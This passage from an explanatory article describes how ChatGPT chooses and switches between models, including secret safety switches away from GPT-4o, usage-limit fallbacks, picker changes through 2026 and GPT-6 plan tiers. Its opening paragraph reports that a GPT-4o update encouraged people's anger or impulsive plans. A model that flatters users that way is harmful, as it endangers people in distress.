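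There is a serious case for the override. The April update had shown that a version of GPT-4o could encourage people's anger or impulsive plans, and a person in distress is poorly placed to judge whether a comforting reply is a good one. Someone who chose a model on a calm day for help with writing may also want a different one in a crisis. These arguments are strongest for acute distress and weaker for ordinary conversations about sad events, which a broad filter for emotional topics may also catch.

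Switching models secretly also undermines the user's ability to choose. Someone who compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 by discussing personal matters may unknowingly be comparing GPT-5 with itself, and may blame GPT-4o for a cold reply that GPT-5 wrote. OpenAI could avoid this and keep the safeguard by labelling each reply with the model that wrote it.

ChatGPT may switch a user to another model for safety reasons, and it also falls back on a smaller model when a user reaches a usage limit. According to OpenAI's notes from 2026, these fallback models do not appear in the picker. So when a Reddit user complained after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "I pick the model I want and it ignores me", the user had no easy way to tell whether the cause was a safety switch, a usage limit or a fault.

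### Selection in late 2026

OpenAI has since moved away from automatic routing for paying users too. In March 2026 it reduced the main picker to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved automatic switching into a settings menu. In June it renamed the options Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, according to how much reasoning they involve. On September 14 it ended automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers. The launch of GPT-5 had made such switching the default just over a year earlier. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety.

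Since GPT-6 arrived in the chat window in October 2026, the user's plan has largely determined the model. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna. Subscribers to the higher plans get GPT-6 Sol and choose how much reasoning it does. The top option, Pro, uses GPT-6 Astra. Users can still select a model by name in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, and in ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks.

In most conversations, users mainly choose between a quick answer and a slower, more careful one. That choice is useful, and people can judge it from experience. But two settings of the same model will probably share most of its blind spots, so a user who suspects an error learns less by changing the setting than by asking a model from another developer.

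OpenAI also removes older models from ChatGPT's picker on a schedule, currently about 90 days after releasing a successor. That is much more notice than GPT-4o's users received, but someone who spends months adapting their work to one model will still have to start again fairly often.

Even a setting that stays in the model picker under the same name can change. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also shortened the Extended setting, which subscribers select when they want more thorough reasoning. It restored Extended to its previous level on February 4, 25 days later.
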